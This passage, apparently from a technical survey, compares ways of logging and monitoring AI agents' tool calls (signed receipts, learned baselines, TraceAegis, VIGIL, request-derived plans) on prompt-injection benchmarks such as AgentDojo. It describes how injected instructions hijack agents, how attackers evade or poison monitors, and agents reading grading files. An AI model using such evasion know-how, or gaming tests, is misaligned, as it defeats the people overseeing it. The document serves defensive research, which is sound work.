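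Records can also have gaps without any attack. Another harness, SWE-agent, rejected some of the model's replies, such as those with several tool calls at once, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, this left tool calls out of the record in 19 of 28 runs. A baseline built from those records would understate how often the model attempted such calls. The researchers examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

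Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no check of the agent's log alone can rule out omitted actions. Suppose the payables agent makes three approved payments in one history. In another, it also makes an unapproved payment and leaves it out of the log. Both histories produce the same log, with the same valid hashes, so nobody can tell from the log which one happened.

The remedy is a second record from a system the agent does not control. For payments, this could be the bank's own list. A payment on the list with no entry in the agent's log means the log is incomplete or somebody else used the account. An entry with no matching payment may describe a payment that failed or one the agent made up. A similar comparison could have exposed the Drift theft, because Salesforce's logs would have contained queries that Drift never made. Customers would have needed access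 to Drift's record to make that comparison.

Dai and colleagues built a second record of this kind, logging traffic to the model and the processes that ran. In one test, they fixed the rules for comparing it with the harness's log before any runs began. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records. An AI attacker that knew the rules then found it could evade them by reusing a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. All 35 such attempts succeeded. After the researchers changed one line of the rules, the attacker failed in all 50 attempts. These are strong results, but the runs lasted at most seven minutes and covered only five harnesses.

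AARM can act as the second writer if it is installed as a gateway on a separate machine. Code inside the agent's own software has the same weakness as the harnesses in these tests, even if it signs every receipt.

An accurate and complete record can still contain unwanted behaviour. Bühler and colleagues ran agents three times on each of 77 tasks. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the grading files in 7%. A baseline built only from successful sessions would have included that behaviour.

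### Log size and personal data

A simple agent's records take up little storage. Entries in the Flight Recorder prototype took 512 bytes each, compared with 272 for a plain log, and writing one took about 48 microseconds. If the payables agent makes 60 tool calls a day, its entries would take up about 31 KB a day. The prototype's events were mostly synthetic, however, and storing full invoices and tool outputs would take far more space. A second record used to check the log would add to the total, and in Dai and colleagues' tests it had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the log.

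Personal data is a harder problem, because invoices contain names and bank details that the company may later have to erase, and deleting an entry would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive contents, storing them separately, and putting only their hash and the decision in the chain. After the retention period, the system clears the contents and records that it has done so, and the chain still verifies. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a similar method based on destroying keys, and caution that whether it satisfies European data protection law depends partly on what the remaining data reveals. A plain hash of a bank account number can reveal the number, since anyone can hash likely numbers and look for a match.

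Some companies will have to keep such records by law. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic logging. Zhao says this requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act does not specify which records would settle a particular dispute about an agent.

### Choosing the data for a baseline

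AARM does not describe how to turn receipts into a baseline. The company must first choose which fields to use. For the payables agent, it would keep the tool, operation, payee, amount, time, network origin and versions, plus each call's position in its session so that a detector can learn the usual order. It would leave out the invoice number, which is new every time and would make every payment look unusual. It should count denied actions separately. Otherwise, if hidden text steered the agent towards the same forbidden tool every day, attempts to use that tool would soon count as normal.

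A longer time window gives a more precise limit but includes older behaviour. Suppose the payables agent prepares an average of 20 payments a day, with a standard deviation of 3. A limit three standard deviations above the average should then be 29 payments. A month contains only about 22 weekdays, so the estimated standard deviation could easily be 30% too high or too low, putting the limit anywhere from 26 to 32. A quarter, with about 65 weekdays, narrows that range to between 27 and 31 and includes a quarter-end peak, but it may also include payments to suppliers the company has since dropped.

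A single baseline for several different jobs would be too loose for each of them. In 92.2% of the comparisons in Bühler and colleagues' tests, the runs in a set were more alike when they were all of the same task than when the set included a run of another task. This supports using a separate baseline for each task, at least for the kind of benchmark work they studied.

The company should keep known incidents in the protected record for investigators but exclude them from the baseline data. It can keep a list of the excluded sessions with the reason for each. It should also exclude the after-effects of incidents, such as payments the agent made in later, otherwise ordinary sessions to a supplier account that an attacker had added.

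Each baseline needs its own version. Zhao calls for run records that identify the model, the tool definitions and controls such as approval gates, so that people can check that a deployed agent is the documented one. The same identifiers show which receipts belong together. When the company installs a new model, it can run that model on last month's invoices with payments switched off, build a provisional baseline from the results, and keep the old baseline in case it has to reverse the change. The baseline file should also list the range of log entries it came from, the exclusions and the root hash. Anyone can then rebuild the baseline and check that nobody has quietly added a payee to the list of normal ones.

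A new agent has no history from which to build a baseline. Test runs help, as does the baseline of a similar agent, though a sister company's payables agent, for example, will have different suppliers. Until the agent has its own record, the company must rely mainly on fixed rules and low payment limits. AARM requires deferral whenever a rule refers to information the session does not yet have. If the rules depend on an anomaly score and a new agent has none, its actions will wait and then time out as denials. The company therefore needs starter rules that do not use the score.

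### Learning from a compromised session

The most serious risk is that the learning period includes an attack nobody has noticed. Suppose an intruder causes the payables agent to make about 35 payments a day on five of the 22 days. The average rises from 20 to 23.4 and the standard deviation from 3 to about 7, which raises the limit from 29 payments to 44. A day with 35 payments would have been five standard deviations above the average in a clean baseline. It is now less than two above, so the intruder can continue without causing an alert.

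Using the median instead of the average reduces the damage, because five bad days move the median only to about 21. The median needs to be paired with a measure of spread that a few extreme days cannot inflate. Neither measure protects lists of addresses or payees, where one appearance can be enough to make an entry normal. For these lists, the company can require an address to appear on several separate days, or have a person confirm each new payee. Human approval is useful evidence but far from conclusive. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts, and warns that overloaded reviewers approve without looking.

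Another protection is to wait before learning from new data. Cloudflare learned of the Drift theft 11 days after the thieves' first login. A baseline updated every night would have accepted their first address as normal by the next morning. With a two-week delay, the baseline would still have excluded that address when Cloudflare learned of the theft. However, the delay also makes every genuine change, such as a new supplier or server, look abnormal for two weeks.

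Some compromises, such as that of Salesloft's GitHub account, last longer than any practical delay. When the company discovers such an intrusion, it has to remove the affected sessions and rebuild every baseline that used them. It can rebuild them only if it still has the payees, amounts and addresses from the clean sessions, so before it starts erasing old receipts, it needs to decide how long to keep those fields.

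## TraceAegis: learning the usual order and content of tool calls

Daily counts and lists of known payees don't track how one tool call leads to the next, so neither would flag a payment made without a supplier lookup. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) describe a system that learns the usual order of an agent's calls and which inputs normally lead to which action. They tested it on a clinic agent and a purchasing agent.

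### What the gateway collects

TraceAegis uses a gateway's log to extract each call's tool, input, output and place in the sequence. It doesn't need the agent's instructions or the model's reasoning, which a company often can't get when another firm supplies the agent.

This makes the system easy to install, but it limits what a check can establish. If the clinic agent read a patient's description and passed the wrong symptom to a tool, every later call could fit that symptom, and nothing in the gateway's log would look odd.

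### Sorting tools into levels

The clinic agent first calls a tool that lists the accepted symptom keywords, then one that recommends departments for the patient's symptoms. Next, it fetches a checklist from each recommended department, using one of 18 department tools. A patient with two complaints may need two departments, and the agent can fetch their checklists in either order.

TraceAegis handles this by giving each tool a level, with level 1 at the top. A tool's level starts as its earliest position in any normal run. Suppose two patients each need orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent calls orthopaedics third and psychiatry fourth for one patient but reverses the order for the other. Each department has come third at least once, so both go on level 3, below the keyword tool on level 1 and the recommendation tool on level 2. Whenever a tool moves up, the algorithm rechecks every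 run that contains it, until no tool moves.

The system then splits each run into units with one tool from each level. A run that visits both departments becomes two units, one going from keywords to recommendation to orthopaedics and the other from keywords to recommendation to psychiatry. An agent can visit two of 18 departments in 306 ordered ways (18 × 17), but these runs contain only 18 different units, so TraceAegis can learn the normal order from far fewer runs.

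Gaps in the data can still cause false alarms. If the agent has only called dermatology after another department, dermatology stays on level 4. The first time the agent sends a patient straight there, it produces an unfamiliar unit.

The method also assumes that a run only moves down the levels, never back up. If the payables agent read an invoice, looked up the supplier, prepared the payment and then read the next invoice in the same run, the method would put all three tools on one level and lose their order. The company would have to treat each invoice as a separate run. A day with 41 payments would then be 41 runs that each look normal, so the company would still need a daily count to notice the volume.

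### Turning examples into rules on content

A language model then reads each unit, including its inputs and outputs. It names the main behaviour, such as "go to orthopaedics", and writes one condition for each call. In the paper's example, the agent records a knee symptom in one unit and then suggests an orthopaedic specialist, which gives the rule "knee pain → orthopaedics". Another unit gives "arm pain → orthopaedics". The model merges the two rules into "knee pain or arm pain → orthopaedics".

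The merging prompt instructs the model to keep conditions that appear in most examples and drop outliers. This partly protects against an occasional bad run in the data, but it can also remove a rare symptom that does belong to the department.

TraceAegis first checks the order of tool calls in a new run and flags the run if any unit is unfamiliar. If the order passes, a language model compares the run's conditions with the learned rule, call by call. A call passes if at least one of its items is similar to an item in the rule, as "chest discomfort" is to "chest pain", even if the call also contains extra items. Accepting similar items avoids alarms over wording, but allowing extra ones could let an attacker add an unexpected item beside an expected one.

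### A normal and an abnormal visit

In the paper's normal run, a patient reports ankle pain and psychological discomfort. The agent calls the two symptom tools, then orthopaedics, then psychiatry. TraceAegis splits the visit into the two units described above, finds both familiar, and then checks the content. If the orthopaedics rule lists only knee and arm pain, the language model must judge whether ankle pain is close enough. It should accept ankle pain, and psychological discomfort plainly suits psychiatry, so the run passes.

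In the abnormal run, a patient reports foot pain, and the agent calls the two symptom tools and then the ear, nose and throat department. The run passes the order check because many genuine patients have followed that path. It fails the content check because foot pain matches none of the conditions for that department. If the agent had called orthopaedics before either symptom tool, the order check alone would have flagged the run.

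### Results on the clinic and purchasing agents

Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. The purchasing agent, built for a fictional carmaker, assigns a request to the equipment or services division, checks the size of the budget and submits the request through the matching tool. In half of each agent's abnormal runs, the tool calls come in an unfamiliar order because of improper requests or malicious text in a tool's response. In the other half, the order is familiar but the content is wrong. For example, the purchasing agent sends a supplier audit, which is a service, to the equipment division.

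The published scores imply that each agent was tested on 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, which would leave 1,000 normal runs for learning. The researchers ran TraceAegis with each of five language models and compared it with the same models judging the runs directly. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. All figures are percentages.

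| Language model | Clinic: TraceAegis precision / recall / F1 | Clinic: model alone, F1 | Purchasing: TraceAegis precision / recall / F1 | Purchasing: model alone, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.2 / 93.3 / 81.4 | 66.6 | 76.7 / 71.3 / 73.9 | 51.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.7 / 97.0 / 94.8 | 86.5 | 94.0 / 93.3 / 93.6 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.7 / 94.0 / 89.7 | 67.0 | 98.9 / 86.3 / 92.2 | 54.3 |
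| Qwen3-235B | 91.8 / 96.7 / 94.2 | 84.3 | 88.3 / 93.0 / 90.6 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.7 / 96.3 / 96.5 | 85.0 | 93.0 / 93.3 / 93.2 | 84.2 |

TraceAegis improved F1 with every model, mostly by finding more of the abnormal runs, but it sometimes raised more false alarms. On the purchasing agent, Qwen3 alone wrongly flagged about 8 of the 300 normal runs, and with TraceAegis it wrongly flagged about 37. All five models are well behind current ones, which might do better with or without the system. The comparison also doesn't show whether TraceAegis beats a simpler learned baseline, such as a list of familiar sequences.

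Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a vulnerability-detection agent in use at a technology company, where an internal team planted attacks. In one attack, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before checking its findings in running software. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 (94.3%) planted anomalies in the order of steps. The paper gives no false-positive rate for this trial.

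### What order catches and what needs content

On the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with an unfamiliar order, whichever model it used. It caught fewer of the runs with a familiar order but the wrong content, 130 of 150 with DeepSeek-V3 and only 64 with Gemma. GPT-OSS caught 13 of these runs without TraceAegis's learned rules and 130 with them.

Checking the order of tool calls can catch skipped steps, steps in the wrong sequence and tools the agent has no reason to use, but not a wrong account number in an otherwise normal payment. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors with and without access to content, on different data. Those that used only tool names, a hash of the arguments and the length of responses reached an AUROC of about 0.64, while those that used the text of arguments and responses exceeded 0.89. The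 attacks in that data mainly alter inputs and outputs, which favours detectors that use the text, but payment fraud often works the same way.

The clinic results are harder to interpret. An order check alone should miss the half of the abnormal runs that keep a familiar order, but when Liu and colleagues removed the content rules, recall with DeepSeek-V3 fell only from 96.3% to 91.7%. Either the language model still judged content in that version, or those runs differed from normal ones in some other way. They were longer, averaging 6.6 calls against 4.7 for normal runs, so length alone could have helped a detector.

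### TrajAD: training on faulty runs

TraceAegis learns only from normal runs, whereas *TrajAD*, by a different team (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trains a small language model on both normal and faulty ones. The model is meant to find the step where an agent first went wrong, so that the agent can go back there and try again. It looks for the agent's own mistakes, such as invalid arguments, endless loops and carrying on after the task is finished. The researchers did not test it on attacks.

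TrajAD started from recorded runs in mathematics, reasoning, coding, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. It made each faulty run by altering one step of a good run and having a language model continue from there, so the exact location of the fault was known. Half of the resulting 63,484 runs were faulty. TrajAD fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 90% of the data and tested it on the rest. Unlike TraceAegis, the TrajAD model reads the agent's written reasoning as well as its calls.

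TrajAD had a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 82.5%. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty runs, was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the training. It identified the faulty step and described the fault acceptably in 53.8% of cases, up from 5.5% before training, but an agent that relied on it would still often go back to the wrong step. Going back also works only for actions that someone can undo. If the payables agent has prepared a payment twice, it is easier to delete the second draft than to recover the money once it has gone to the supplier.

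The training carried over fairly well to new kinds of task. A version trained without the simulated physical tasks had a macro-F1 of 83.1% on them, almost the same as when they were included. The score for finding the faulty step fell more, from 52.5% to 38.3%.

### VIGIL: checking runs against written rules

Some rules don't need to be learned because they are already written down. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its rules from the documentation of skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that people add to agents. A language model translates these rules into a small formal language. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true at once, then checks the recorded calls against them. The language model plays no part in this check, so the same translated rules and the same record always give the same result.

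The formal language can forbid an action or require one action before or after another. It can also require both actions to concern the same item. For example, the payables company could require every payment to follow a lookup of the same supplier. If the agent looked up supplier 118 and paid supplier 204, the order of tools would be normal, but the payment would break the rule. VIGIL can block a call that breaks such a rule before it runs. If a rule requires a later action, such as filing a receipt, VIGIL has to wait until the run ends to check it.

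Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 runs, of which 72 broke a rule. It found 69 of the 72 and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 harmless runs, for a recall of 95.8% and a precision of 89.6%. Claude Opus 4.6, given the full runs and the same rules, found 48 of the violations and raised 5 false alarms. Without argument values, VIGIL's recall fell to 63.9%, which is more evidence that checking the names and order of tool calls is not enough. The researchers excluded runs where it was unclear whether the agent had broken a rule, so results in everyday use would probably be worse. In a separate trial on 216 runs of skills released by companies and open-source projects, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them.

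The errors had identifiable causes. In one missed case, the agent's record showed only that a script had run, not that it had created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file. AgentSpy's operating-system recorder is meant to fill this gap. In one false alarm, VIGIL flagged a single rescheduled meeting because the translation had dropped the word "bulk" from the documentation's restriction on bulk changes to a calendar.

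### Learned against written baselines

Written rules, like fixed gates, miss dangers nobody listed, but a learned baseline can flag them if they change the order or content of tool calls. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system of written rules for agents, notes that rules can give consistent verdicts and still be incomplete. Adding rules after each attack may not help much against new attacks. In an experiment in *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), a system generated 97 rules from observed attacks. The success rate of those attacks fell from 36.6% to 23.2%, but the rate for attacks held back for testing fell only from 28.9% to 26.5%.

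Learned baselines have the opposite weakness, because any bad habit in the training data counts as normal. If the payables agent had always skipped the supplier lookup, only a written rule would catch the omission.

Alerts based on written rules are easier to explain. VIGIL can identify the rule and the call that broke it, which gives a clerk enough information to act. TraceAegis can show which unit was unfamiliar or which condition failed, but a person has to judge whether an unfamiliar path was wrong or merely new. TrajAD identifies a step, but it picks the right one only about half the time.

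Hand-written and learned baselines both need upkeep. When the company adds a tool, it has to write rules for it or collect enough normal runs to learn from. When the company drops a step, an editor can delete a hand-written rule. TraceAegis is designed so that new runs never cancel relationships it has already learned, so removing an old path means rebuilding the baseline without the runs that contained it.

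Switching to a new model may require less work than adding a new tool. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that a single diagram of permitted steps fitted the runs of four models on a customer-service benchmark, which suggests that tools, tasks and instructions shape the order of calls more than the model does. However, a diagram that permitted almost any sequence of steps would also fit, so it is still worth testing the new model on old invoices.

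*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes a firewall called Praetor that learns permitted sequences and ranges of arguments from verified normal runs, then blocks everything else. No multi-step attack succeeded in its three structured workflows. But when nobody maintained the learned limits on arguments, 18% of attempts to swap in similar-sounding text got past them. Dang concludes that sensitive values need an exact list. It therefore makes sense for the payables agent to combine a written list of approved accounts with a learned baseline for the rest.

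Mistakes also do more harm when the system blocks actions. Praetor caused 2.0% of harmless tasks to fail. If each of the payables agent's 20 daily payments counts as a task, that's about two failed payments a week. An alert sent to a clerk would be less disruptive, so the company might block only actions that break written rules and use the learned baseline for alerts.

### What balanced tests of fixed workflows leave unknown

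With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 21 of the 300 normal purchasing runs, or 7%. At 20 invoices a day, that rate would give the payables company about seven false alarms a week. We can't tell from the test how many real attacks would be flagged alongside them, because the researchers chose the share of abnormal runs. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, point out that TraceAegis and TrajAD were both tested on balanced sets of normal and abnormal runs, and measure how other detectors perform when attacks are rare or tools are new.

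Even the 7% may not hold outside the test. The normal runs came from the same workflow as the training runs, with no new supplier, policy change or quarter-end rush. The training data also contained no undetected attacks. A company could check whether the figure holds by training on one quarter's records and counting false alarms in the next.

This approach is harder to apply to agents with less predictable jobs. The clinic agent, the purchasing agent and the company agent in the attack trial all follow fixed workflows. Datadog's conference talk *profiling coding agents via tool calls* describes 656 runs by Claude models. The number, order and variety of tool calls identified misbehaviour with 100% precision on well-defined tasks, but the method failed on vague ones. About 30% of the misaligned runs looked normal until someone compared their outputs. Datadog sells monitoring software, so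 its account of where the method fails is more persuasive than its claim of perfect precision.

The TraceAegis tests also did not include an attacker who knew the baseline and tried to stay within it. Such an attacker could have the payables agent follow the usual order: read the invoice, look up the supplier and prepare a payment of a typical size. If the attacker had also changed the account number in the supplier's record, every call would be consistent with the one before.

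## The Silverfort experiment: a user's habits against the user's request

TraceAegis suits agents that do the same job every day. An office assistant that answers email, books meetings and finds files makes calls in no fixed order that a monitor could learn, because each request is different. A monitor could instead learn the user's habits, or check each call against the user's latest request. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tests both approaches on the same simulated sessions. Checking calls against the request was far better at detecting injected calls, but it did not detect when someone else had taken over the session. The user's habits were a weak indicator of such takeovers.

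### The AgentDojo benchmark

The data comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of prompt injection. It simulates four environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Together they have 97 ordinary user tasks, and each has a set of goals for an attacker, who plants instructions in material the agent will read. At the bank, for example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker plants an instruction to send the attacker as much money as possible. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 attack cases.

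Code checks the state of the environment after each run to decide whether the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because the planted text might fool it too. The benchmark also measures how many user tasks the agent completes, since a defence could stop every attack by stopping the agent from doing any work. This measure is flawed when an attack is present. In an example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the planted text replaces the contents of the bill, so the agent can't find out whom to pay even if it ignores the attacker.

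Shavit used published logs of attacks on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The attacker told the agent to carry out the attacker's task before the user's, and the attack succeeded in 300 of the 629 runs.

### A plan drawn from the request

Before the agent starts work, a language model (GPT-5.2) receives the user's request, the agent's standing instructions and a list of every available tool. It writes a plan that names the tools the request should need, limits some of their arguments and may require one step to come before another. The model writes this plan before it receives any email, web page or tool output, so text planted in those sources can't add anything to the plan.

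The model may restrict an argument only if the request determines its value. If a user asks the assistant to email Anna, the plan can require Anna's address. If the user asks it to pay the bill in a file, the plan leaves the account number unrestricted because the agent has to read it from the file. On average, a plan permits 4.1 of the 11 to 28 available tools.

Ordinary code then compares every call with the plan, which takes a median of 5.7 microseconds. It blocks a call if the tool is not in the plan or is called before its turn, and flags a call with an unexpected argument for review. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks who else is coming to a networking event and wants their email addresses. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a planted instruction to email the attacker, which GPT-4o followed in the logged run. The audit would have blocked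 that call and allowed the two lookups.

A plan needs no history, so it works on an agent's first day. It would add little for the payables agent, because the request is always to process the invoices in the mailbox. A person could write that plan once, and it would still not specify the account number.

### A fingerprint and its Mahalanobis distance

The fingerprint describes a principal's last 20 tool calls in 52 numbers. For each of the workspace's 24 tools, it records how often the tool appears and how varied its arguments are. Variety is measured by entropy, which is zero when the value is always the same and rises as the values become more evenly spread. The other four numbers describe the gaps between calls: their average, their variance and two measures of the shape of their distribution.

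To compare this list with a baseline, the detector needs a single measure of how unusual the whole list is. Separate z-scores don't provide one because they ignore correlations between the numbers. Suppose the payables agent averages 20 payments and 20 supplier lookups a day, each with a standard deviation of 3, and the two counts have a correlation of 0.8. On Monday it makes 26 payments and 26 lookups, and on Tuesday it makes 26 payments but only 14 lookups. All four counts are two standard deviations from the average. Monday is just a busy day, but on Tuesday at least 12 payments seem to have had no lookup of their own.

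The Mahalanobis distance, D, separates the two days. For two features with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation r, it is given by

D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

For Monday, D² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.4, so D is 2.1. For Tuesday, the middle term changes sign and D² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40, so D is 6.3. With 52 features, the same principle applies, using a matrix of all their variances and correlations.

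If two features have almost always moved together, 1 − r² is close to zero and a trivial departure from that pattern produces a huge distance. Shavit prevents this by adding a small constant to each variance. A constant of 0.1, which one version of the fingerprint uses, would reduce Tuesday's distance from 6.3 to 5.2.

The distance also needs a threshold. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) describes a monitor that applies the same distance to five running scores. An unusual combination, such as a jump in efficiency with a drop in safety, triggers human oversight or automatic mitigation. The monitor takes its threshold from the chi-square distribution, which gives the expected spread of D² when the features follow a bell curve. For two features and a 5% false-positive rate, the limit on D is about 2.4, which would flag Tuesday but not Monday. Real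 counts and timings often don't follow a bell curve, so it is safer to set the threshold from harmless sessions, as Shavit did.

Shavit tested two baselines for the fingerprint. The cross-session baseline uses a principal's earlier harmless sessions. The per-session baseline uses only the current session. It updates with each call and gives no score before the 20th call.

### Twelve simulated principals

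AgentDojo's runs are only three to five calls long, too short to reveal anyone's habits. Shavit therefore joined 20 to 30 workspace tasks into sessions of about 51 calls. Each of 12 invented principals received a random mix of email, calendar, file and other tasks, and a personal pace. For each principal, the cross-session baseline had 24 sessions to learn from. The test used 20 more harmless sessions and 20 for each of three conditions:

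- In a takeover, another person's tasks begin somewhere between 30% and 70% of the way through the session. Shavit chose the principal whose mix of tasks differed most.
- In drift, the other person's tasks become gradually more likely from 40% of the way through.
- In a hijack, attacked runs replace one or two tasks in an otherwise normal session, and only the malicious calls count as harmful.

The table gives recall per call at a threshold that flags 5% of harmless calls. The plan in this test checked tools and arguments but not the order of calls.

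| Detector | Takeover | Drift | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-session fingerprint | 24.2% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Per-session fingerprint | 11.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Plan drawn from the request | 5.3% | 5.0% | 76.2% |

Flagging 5% of calls at random would also catch about 5% of the harmful ones, so the plan did no better than chance on takeover and drift. The cross-session fingerprint did better than chance on takeovers, but it would be hard to use. At this threshold, a harmless session of 51 calls contains two or three flagged calls on average, and somebody would have to review them or ask the user to prove their identity again. A takeover in the test lasted about 25 calls, which gave the detector several chances to flag it, but those chances are far from independent because each window of 20 calls shares 19 with the one before.

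### Why each detector misses what the other can see

If a thief takes over a user's assistant and asks it to find last year's contracts, that request produces a new plan that permits a file search, and the assistant's calls match the plan. Comparing calls with the plan can show that the assistant is doing what someone asked, but not whether that person is the legitimate user.

The fingerprint has the opposite difficulty, because an attack may change it too little to stand out. The hijacked sessions contained about two malicious calls each. In a window of 20 calls, one extra email changes the frequency of the email tool by five percentage points, and that frequency could easily vary by more on a normal morning. The agent also makes its injected calls inside the real user's session, so most of the window reflects that user's real habits.

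The weakness on takeovers is also partly due to the window. Five calls after another person takes over, 15 of the 20 calls in the window still belong to the original user. A longer window would give a steadier picture of a person's habits but take longer to reflect a change. The weakness also came partly from overlap between the principals' habits, since they all drew on the same 40 tasks.

The per-session fingerprint works poorly in short sessions. In a separate test with sessions of about 20 calls, it was active for only 10% of calls and performed close to chance. For people who use an assistant for five minutes at a time, the detector would need a baseline built across sessions. That requires keeping a record of each person's behaviour, which raises the same storage and personal data problems as AARM's receipts.

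Neither fingerprint would help with a dormant backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears. A plan might still block the triggered call if the call used a tool the request did not need, though Shavit did not test this.

Shavit had hoped to combine the two approaches by adding the results of the plan check to the fingerprint as further features, since a user whose calls kept departing from the plan might not be the real user. Adding them made the cross-session fingerprint worse at detecting takeovers, by 4.7 percentage points, and drift, by 3.6 points. It improved the detection of hijacks by 4.9 points, but the plan alone was still far better at detecting them. A company that wants both should keep them as separate alarms, checking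 the user's identity after a fingerprint alarm and the action after a plan alarm.

### The price of a strict plan

The plan's security results come from replaying the logged runs on 76 tasks that Shavit kept out of development. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 45.7% of these runs. With all the plan's checks, 3.3% of attacks would have succeeded, but the audit flagged at least one call in 40% of the harmless tasks.

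Some attacks begin with a harmless step, such as searching the user's email for a security code before sending it elsewhere. For the 3.3% figure, an attack counts as stopped only if the audit flags its first malicious call, even if that call is a search. In the table, it counts as stopped if the audit flags the first call that could do damage.

| Checks applied | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
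|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, local reads exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
| Tools, arguments and order, local reads exempt | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |

The list of tools provides most of the protection. Checking the order of calls stops a few more attacks but nearly doubles the share of harmless tasks blocked. Checking order helped much more in TraceAegis, which learned the order from hundreds of runs of a fixed workflow. Here a language model has to predict the order before the work begins, and an agent often has several sensible ways to do a job.

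Many false alarms came from simple lookups that were not in the plan. Shavit sorted AgentDojo's tools by hand into 44 local reads (which look at the user's own data, such as email, files and calendar), 24 tools that change something or send it out, and one that fetches web pages. Exempting the local reads from the audit did not let any more attacks reach a damaging step, because the agent still had to send or change something afterwards. Exempting the web tool as well raised attack success from 2.0% to 5.8%, since an agent can leak data by putting it in the web address it requests.

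The exemption works only if that sorting is correct. A company with several hundred tools would have to classify each one and check again whenever a tool changed. The exemption also works only if reading alone does no harm, which may not be true if the agent shows what it reads to someone who should not see it.

Even the list of tools alone flags 16.2% of harmless tasks, or 8.8% if local reads are exempt. About 15% of the harmless runs used a tool missing from their plan. *aiAuthZ* reports a similar problem with a strict list of permitted actions at AgentDojo's bank. The list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 100% to 80%. The payables agent would have the same problem with every new supplier.

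A simpler defence worked almost as well as the plan. AgentDojo includes a filter in which a language model chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts, and the agent gets only those tools. In complete runs with the same GPT-4o agent, the filter reduced attack success to 6.5%, and the agent completed as many harmless tasks as before. In a complete run, an agent with fewer tools can look for another way to do its job, whereas the replay has to count a blocked task as failed. Shavit therefore doesn't claim that the audit beats the filter. For a company that can change its agent's software, the filter looks like the better starting point.

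### What a second reviewer clears

Shavit sends the calls that remain flagged to a reasoning model, again GPT-5.2, which can clear a call or keep the flag. The model receives the request, the plan, the earlier calls with their arguments, the flagged call and the reason for the flag. It does not receive tool outputs, so planted text can reach it only if the agent copied that text into an argument. It can run small calculations, for example to test whether a recipient's name appears in the request. If anything goes wrong, the flag stays.

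With all the checks on and no exemption for reads, the reviewer cleared 23 of 73 harmless calls and one of 238 malicious ones, an email search that also fitted the user's task. With local reads exempt and no check on order, it cleared 7 of the 28 remaining harmless calls and none of the 226 malicious ones. This reduced the share of harmless tasks flagged from 27.6% to 21.1%, measured on one of the three sets of plans. The median review took 3.6 seconds.

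The reviewer is cautious partly because it has so little information. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file and the audit flags the payment. The reviewer can see that the user wanted a payment, but it can't open the bill to check the account number. Showing it the bill would allow that check but would also expose the reviewer to whatever an attacker had written there. The company could instead have ordinary code compare the number with its supplier records and give the reviewer only the result.

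No attacker in these tests tried to deceive the reviewer. An attacker could put a persuasive sentence in a tool-call argument, such as the subject line of an email, and Shavit's only protection against this is an instruction to treat arguments as untrusted data.

### Old logs and newer attacks

All the plan's security figures are for a 2024 model. Shavit also ran a live pilot with GPT-5.2 on 10 tasks, with two attacks on each. The planted text reached the agent all 20 times, and the agent never followed it. Because no attack succeeded, Shavit did not rerun the pilot with the audit on. The replay also assumes that a blocked agent gives up, but a live agent might find another way to reach the attacker's goal.

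Twenty failed attacks don't prove that a model is safe. Even if the runs were independent, an attack with a 14% success rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a contest with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

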